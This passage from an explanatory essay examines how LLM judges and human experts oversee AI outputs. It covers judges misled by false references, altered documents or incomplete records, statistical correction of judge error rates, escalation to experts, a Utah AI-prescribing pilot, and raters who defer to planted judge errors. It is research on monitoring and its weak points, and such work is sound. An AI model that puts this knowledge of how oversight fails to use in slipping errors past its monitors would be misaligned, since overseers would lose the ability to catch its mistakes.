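| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The weaker judges failed mostly by rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. More detailed instructions and requests for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 were much less affected.

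Outside the experiment, a judge can reasonably ignore a wrong reference, such as a faulty answer key in Humanity's Last Exam. But the judge may also ignore a correct reference that it finds implausible, such as one stating a legal rule that changed after the judge was trained.

A judge does not necessarily grade less accurately when the reference contradicts its own answer. Lee and colleagues also took questions that a judge had got wrong and replaced the original reference with the judge's wrong answer. The judge graded about as accurately with either reference. This fits the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, where correct references helped greatly on questions the judges could not answer.

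A judge's beliefs can also interfere with its grading when it has no reference. In the question test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. They suspect the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and grade against that, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

### False text that looks authoritative

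A judge may also trust a document too much. The evidence comes from models answering questions, but a judge has to weigh documents against its own knowledge in much the same way. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union legal act affects another (for example, by implicitly repealing it) and on questions from medical exams.

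The models answered questions with no documents, with helpful ones, and with altered ones. In the altered documents, another model had changed details such as the date a law took effect or a patient's symptoms so that the text pointed towards a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to ignore material that seemed misleading.

| Model | Law: none | Law: helpful | Law: altered | Medicine: none | Medicine: helpful | Medicine: altered |
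|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

Most scores with altered documents are below the 25% expected from guessing, because the text steered the models towards particular wrong answers. Even when Molfetta and colleagues altered only a fifth of the material, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on law fell to about 36%, from 88% with the correct documents.

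The test is severe, because a person with only the altered document could not have known that a date was wrong. But Gemini had answered 70.5% of the legal questions correctly from memory, and it abandoned most of those answers when the text contradicted them. An overseer could make the same mistake when a search returns an outdated page, as often happens with searches for South Korea's fire-safety code.

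Molfetta and colleagues argue that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine. Their results support this most clearly for the two gpt-oss models. With altered documents, Gemini also did very badly on medicine, and the smaller models did worse on medicine than on law. Helpful documents, however, clearly made more difference in law, raising Gemini's score by 27 points, compared with about 3 in medicine.

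These models accepted false text, while the judges in Lee's experiment often rejected false references. One likely reason is that Lee's references gave only an answer, which contradicted familiar facts, whereas the altered documents gave detailed, plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion. So a developer cannot assume that a judge that resists one kind of false information will resist another.

### Records with gaps

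A source can mislead without containing a false statement. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 replacements among internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, minus any sentence saying that one had replaced the other.

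Judges that also had a correct record caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record lists the old document as in force | Record lists no replacement | "In force" record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
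|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini could infer nearly every replacement from the two documents, but almost never reported one when the record listed the old document as current. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. The problem recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements.

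When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the judges caught most of the errors they had missed when given the record without a warning, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported a replacement in 8 of 48 cases where a newer standard had only amended an older one, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have led the judges to disregard the record, including its correct entries, rather than weigh it more carefully.

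Keeping the two checks separate may work better. A program could look up each citation in the record while a judge without the record compares the documents. On Shah and colleagues' figures, the program would catch the 24 outdated citations still listed and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24, or 47 of 48 in total. Gemini caught only 25 when it used the incomplete record itself. The separate judge would still raise some false alarms. The test also covers only whole documents with a single replacement, which are much simpler than most amended legislation.

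### Facts without the reasoning

A judge can have a complete and correct source and still misjudge whether an argument is valid. Findeis and colleagues tested judges on 116 arithmetic word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each problem contained every fact needed, and the judges could run code, but they chose the right solution only about 56% of the time. A judge with a detailed prompt and no tools did better.

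Poor judgements become more harmful when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their work after reading a judge's report, then scored the result with a program. In one test, the models had to follow instructions about things such as format and length. They met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, because they changed things that had been right. Feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions raised the figure from 84% to 88%, but telling the models to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%.

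In another test, Llama 3.1 8B revised its solutions to arithmetic problems using feedback from a judge. Before revision, 88% of the solutions were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw each problem and solution, but only about a fifth of its criticisms were justified. Its feedback led Llama to correct 23 wrong solutions and make 29 correct ones wrong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same solutions, the share of correct solutions rose by 5.7 percentage points. Both judges had all the facts they needed, so the difference came from how well they reasoned.

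## Calling in experts

An expert can supply the facts and reasoning that an overseer lacks, but can rarely check everything a system produces. Developers can use experts' limited time in four ways, one of which is escalation, where a judge passes selected cases to an expert.

| Use of expert time | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rubric | Every verdict on a point the rubric covers | Misses errors nobody anticipated |
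| Labelling a small sample | The estimate of how often the system is wrong | Leaves most individual errors in place |
| Correcting or training the judge | Later verdicts on similar cases | Can pass on the expert's own biases |
| Deciding escalated cases | The cases the judge passes on | Misses errors the judge is confident about |

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 800 are wrong. An LLM judge accepts 400 of the wrong answers and 95% of the 9,200 right ones. It therefore accepts 9,140 answers and rejects 860, more than half of which are right.

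### Writing the rubric

Writing a rubric is the most efficient use of an expert's time, because a judge can apply it to any number of answers. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria in this way. In GreekBarBench, the stronger judges did better when lawyers had highlighted the essential points.

A written rule is little use if the judge can't tell when it applies. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three LLM judges score chatbots' replies to people seeking support. The rubric capped the empathy score at 3 out of 5 for replies that offered only a show of validation. On the replies where the judges and a psychologist differed most about empathy, the judges gave 4 or 5 and the psychologist gave 1 or 2.

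Developers can save expert time by first eliminating plainly unsuitable LLM judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, checked five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing scores, disagreement with other judges and favouritism towards related models. They found that some answers from one of the coaching models were cut off, and that one judge reported invented facts where no other judge did. No expert has yet graded the coach, and DeShong and colleagues warn that judges can agree and still be wrong. They propose that experts eventually grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

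### Correcting the judge's average

A judge's count of failures can mislead even when it looks accurate. The judge in the example rejects 860 answers, close to the 800 that are actually wrong, but only because its 400 misses nearly cancel its 460 false alarms. If the system improved until 2% of its answers were wrong, the same judge would reject 5.9% of all answers.

Anyone who knew the judge's error rates could correct for them. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $t$ the share of right answers the judge accepts (its true acceptance rate), and $f$ its false acceptance rate. The share of all answers it accepts is

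$$A = (1-\theta)\,t + \theta f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{t - A}{t - f}$$

In the example, $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.5$ and $A = 0.914$, which gives $\theta = 0.036/0.45 = 8\%$, the correct figure.

Developers have to estimate $t$ and $f$, and a small error in $t$ changes the result a lot. If they put $t$ at 93%, the formula gives 3.7% wrong answers, and if they put it at 97%, it gives 11.9%. The result is much less sensitive to $f$, because few answers are wrong. Putting $f$ at 40% gives 6.5%, and putting it at 60% gives 10.3%.

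Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this problem with a method called constrained maximum likelihood. Applied to the example, it works as follows:

1. Experts label a random sample of answers that the judge has also graded. In a typical sample of 200, they would find 16 wrong answers, of which the judge accepted 8, and 184 right ones, of which it accepted 175.
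2. These counts give a plausible range for each of the judge's rates. Using the 75% intervals that Shen and colleagues chose, $f$ lies between about 37% and 63%, and $t$ between about 93% and 96%.
3. The judge alone grades the other 9,800 answers.
4. A program searches for the values of $\theta$, $t$ and $f$ that make all these results most probable, while keeping $t$ and $f$ inside their ranges.

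In the last step, the program maximises

$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& n_{wa}\log(\theta f) + n_{wr}\log(\theta(1-f)) + n_{ra}\log((1-\theta)t) \\ &+ n_{rr}\log((1-\theta)(1-t)) + N_a\log A + N_r\log(1-A)\end{aligned}$$

The first four terms cover the expert-labelled answers. The judge accepted $n_{wa}$ of the wrong answers and rejected $n_{wr}$, and it accepted $n_{ra}$ of the right answers and rejected $n_{rr}$. Of the answers that only the judge graded, it accepted $N_a$ and rejected $N_r$.

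Chance results in a small expert sample can push the estimated rates to implausible values. The ranges limit this, but they add a small bias when a true rate falls outside its range.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks that required little specialist knowledge: estimating how often one model misclassified toxic comments and how often another gave unsafe replies. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) was up to about 9% lower than that of the best comparable methods. A version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. Because squared error normally falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more expert labels. The benefit was largest when labels were scarce.

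Even the best unbiased correction gains little, because most of the expert effort goes into finding out how often the judge errs. With the judge in the example, this correction would make 200 expert labels worth about 245. But if developers knew the judge's two rates exactly, a formula from Shen and colleagues implies that the same labels would be worth about 2,000.

Rates that developers measured on an earlier system may be wrong for a new one, because the new system may make subtler mistakes. The bias from a wrong rate does not shrink as the judge grades more answers. Even with a perfect estimate of the average, developers would not know which 400 of the accepted answers are wrong.

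### Training the judge on an expert's corrections

Developers can also use an expert's ratings to change the judge itself. Keeman and Keeman built such a judge to assess the psychological safety of chatbots. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 3,000 chatbot replies on six qualities, such as empathy and crisis handling, and noted whether the user was in crisis. A psychologist scored 201 of the replies, and Keeman and Keeman compared the psychologist's scores with the three models' scores on 173 of them.

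The judges differed most where mistakes could do harm. One user had the means of self-harm at hand, and the chatbot answered warmly but didn't direct the user to help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave this reply 5 out of 5 for both empathy and crisis handling, while the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

Keeman and Keeman used the psychologist's ratings to decide how much to trust each judge on each quality. For empathy, they weighted Claude's score at 60%, GPT's at 25% and Gemini's at 15%. The psychologist admitted to regarding medication advice as safe unless it named a specific dose, so Keeman and Keeman relied more on the stricter judges for that advice.

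They then trained an open model, Gemma 4, to reproduce the weighted scores. Because failing replies were rare, they at first included each one three times in the training data. Most of these failures concerned advice or unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, so the model learned to mark replies down on those two qualities indiscriminately. Repeating only the rarer kinds of failure largely solved this. The table compares the original and trained models' scores with the weighted scores. Intraclass correlation measures how closely two sets of scores match, and 1 is a perfect match.

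| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (intraclass correlation) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Empathy (intraclass correlation) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Safety of advice (intraclass correlation) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Avoiding dependence (intraclass correlation) | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Detecting a crisis (Cohen's kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Share of failing replies it caught | 22% | 49% |

The trained model detected 92% of the crises. It also raised some false alarms, but in a system that alerts a person, these are safer than missed crises. It still missed half of the failing replies.

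These figures measure how well the model learned the weighted scores, not how well it agrees with psychologists. They also cover all 3,000 replies, apparently including those used in training. The weights depend on one psychologist, who helped design the test and scored crisis handling in only about 11 replies.

The method also cannot teach the model anything that all three judges missed. For the self-harm reply, even the best of them gave 4 for empathy, so no weighting of their scores could produce the psychologist's 0. Keeman and Keeman conclude that closing this gap would require training directly on human judgements.

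### Passing on uncertain cases

Developers can use escalation to choose which answers experts check. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for deciding when to accept a judge's choice between two answers. If the judge's confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. The paper doesn't send these remaining cases to an expert, but a developer could.

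Asking judges directly how confident they were did not work, because they overestimated how often people would agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge a few examples of one person's preferences, asked for a verdict, and repeated this with examples from other people. They counted the judge's confidence as low if these simulated people disagreed.

The method sets the threshold using a calibration set, typically 500 cases that people have already decided. It starts with a very strict threshold and gradually lowers it. Suppose the user will tolerate 10% disagreement with people. At one threshold, the judge decides 300 of the 500 cases and disagrees with people on 20, or 6.7%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 8.9%, which is within the limit. At a lower threshold, the judge decides 350 cases and disagrees on 28, or 8%, but the true rate could be as high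 as 10.2%, so the method keeps the stricter threshold.

The resulting guarantee is

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of disagreement. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to 10%. The table shows how often different approaches reached the required agreement when the researchers split the data at random 1,000 times.

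| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Required agreement | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4 judged every case | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |
| GPT-4 judged cases where its own probability reached the required level | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| Method with calibrated thresholds | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of cases that method decided | 55.7% | 63.2% |

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. It still held in a test where the new cases and the calibration set contained answers from different chatbots, but a change of subject could be a bigger problem.

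A larger problem for specialist work is that the method guarantees agreement with people, who may be wrong. People also tended to disagree more on the cases the judge left undecided, where an average of 81.5% shared the majority view, compared with 90.2% on the cases it decided. The confidence score therefore detects differences of opinion, but it may not detect when a judge doesn't know a fact that experts agree on.

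The guarantee also does not limit how often the judge accepts wrong answers. The judge in the example is right on 91.4% of answers, so it would meet a 90% target without referring any cases to an expert.

### What 500 expert reviews can find

Suppose an expert has time to review 500 of the 9,140 accepted answers and recognises every error. A random sample would contain about 22 of the 400 missed errors, since $500 \times 400/9{,}140 \approx 22$. If the judge could instead flag the 500 answers it was least sure about, and these included half of the missed errors, the expert would find 200.

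| Share of missed errors in the unsure pile | Errors the expert finds | Errors still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in a random sample | 22 | 378 |
| 10% | 40 | 360 |
| 25% | 100 | 300 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |

The benefit of calling in experts depends on whether the judge can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The best LLM judges of the German medical answers never abstained, so they would have referred no answers to experts. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that a second judge often repeats the first one's confident errors, which makes those errors hard to find by comparing judges.

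A random sample finds fewer errors but lets the expert estimate how many remain. From 22 errors in 500 answers, the expert could estimate that the judge had missed between about 270 and 600. Reviewing only the unsure pile would not show how many errors are in the other 8,640 accepted answers. If the expert instead reviewed 400 answers from the pile and 100 from the rest, they would find about 160 errors in the pile and two in the rest. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but those 100 answers would show if many of the rest were wrong.

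### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah authorised a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. Physicians know this subject well, so the main constraint is their time. As ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes, their review loosens in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
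- For up to 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The company can move on only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

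These targets leave much uncertainty. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 170. An agreement rate also gives the same weight to a dangerous prescription as to a harmless difference over treatment. If physicians see the system's choice before making their own, they may agree with it more often.

The monthly sample can miss rare errors. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were unsafe, a 10% sample would miss all ten about one month in three. Reviewing every side effect helps, but only after a patient has been harmed.

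The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to twelve months and makes the company responsible for monitoring it. The company may not use its terms of service to exclude its liability for physical harm, and the state does not endorse the technology.

Experts do not always have the final word. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The Utah Department of Commerce thanked the members for their clinical expertise and defended the pilot's place in its programme (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). By October, the state had added three more pilots that could eventually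 run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

### Experts who see the judge's verdict first

Showing experts an AI judge's verdict could save time, but they may then overlook its mistakes. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, first alone and then with access to an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the judge could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the changes.

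When asked about the 26 false scores planted among the judge's, the raters disagreed with 44% of them. They also disagreed with 10% of the judge's sound scores. They disagreed with 55% of the false scores that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. The planted errors were relatively easy to check because the researchers had excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video.

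Raters often noticed an error without changing their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI score was false and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revised scores moved towards a planted error, but they compare this figure with a share of all scores, revised or not. If this second 17% is also a share of all scores, most of the revisions moved towards the error.

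When the raters could see the judge's original scores, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the reference scores came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. Measured against references based only on the raters' blind scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the improvement may come from the raters scoring the same videos twice.

The raters disagreed considerably when working alone, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38. Seeing the AI scores raised alpha to 0.50. Dong and colleagues take this as independent evidence that the AI judge helped, but people who see the same suggestion may agree more whether or not it is right.

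If the expert in the 500-answer example also caught only 44% of errors, they would find 88 of the 200 errors in the unsure pile. Experts would be less likely to defer to the judge if they recorded their own verdict before seeing the judge's, but this takes more of their time.

The judge also caught a mistake that all 12 raters had missed. A biology video said that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy it before this division begins. All the raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge it. The raters were experienced teachers, but not necessarily experts in the subject of each video.

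### When the system knows more than the experts

Experts' mistakes affect every use of their time. Suppose experts in the original example overlook a quarter of the wrong answers. The bias-corrected estimate of the error rate would then converge on 6% instead of 8%, and more labels from the same experts would not fix it. An expert deciding escalated cases might overturn a right answer because it contradicts a belief that most of the field shares.

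A recent case from cryptography shows what experts can still contribute when an AI system produces results they had not found. Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about regular grids of points, which researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The company shared the results with several cryptographers on November 16, 2026, and their panel published its assessment two weeks later.

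The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not threaten current US standards in practice. It outperforms earlier attacks only on much larger systems. Against the current standards, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also found that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

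The panel's main contribution was working out what the results meant for systems in use. A proof checker can confirm that an attack works as stated, but not whether a bank should change its software. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would make it practical. It therefore recommended precautions that are useful either way, such as combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so their owners can replace a scheme quickly.

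Expert scrutiny provides less assurance once AI systems can find what experts miss. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Public research had not exposed these weaknesses.

According to the same statement, cryptographers trust a system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it. Nobody has to understand the system better than its designer, and a successful attack is usually easy to verify. But survival means little if the attackers are too weak. When AI models are the strongest attackers available, overseers will need them to do the testing, and models that share a blind spot may all miss the same flaw. Medicine and law offer fewer opportunities for such tests, because a mistaken treatment or legal opinion may be discovered only after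 someone has relied on it.
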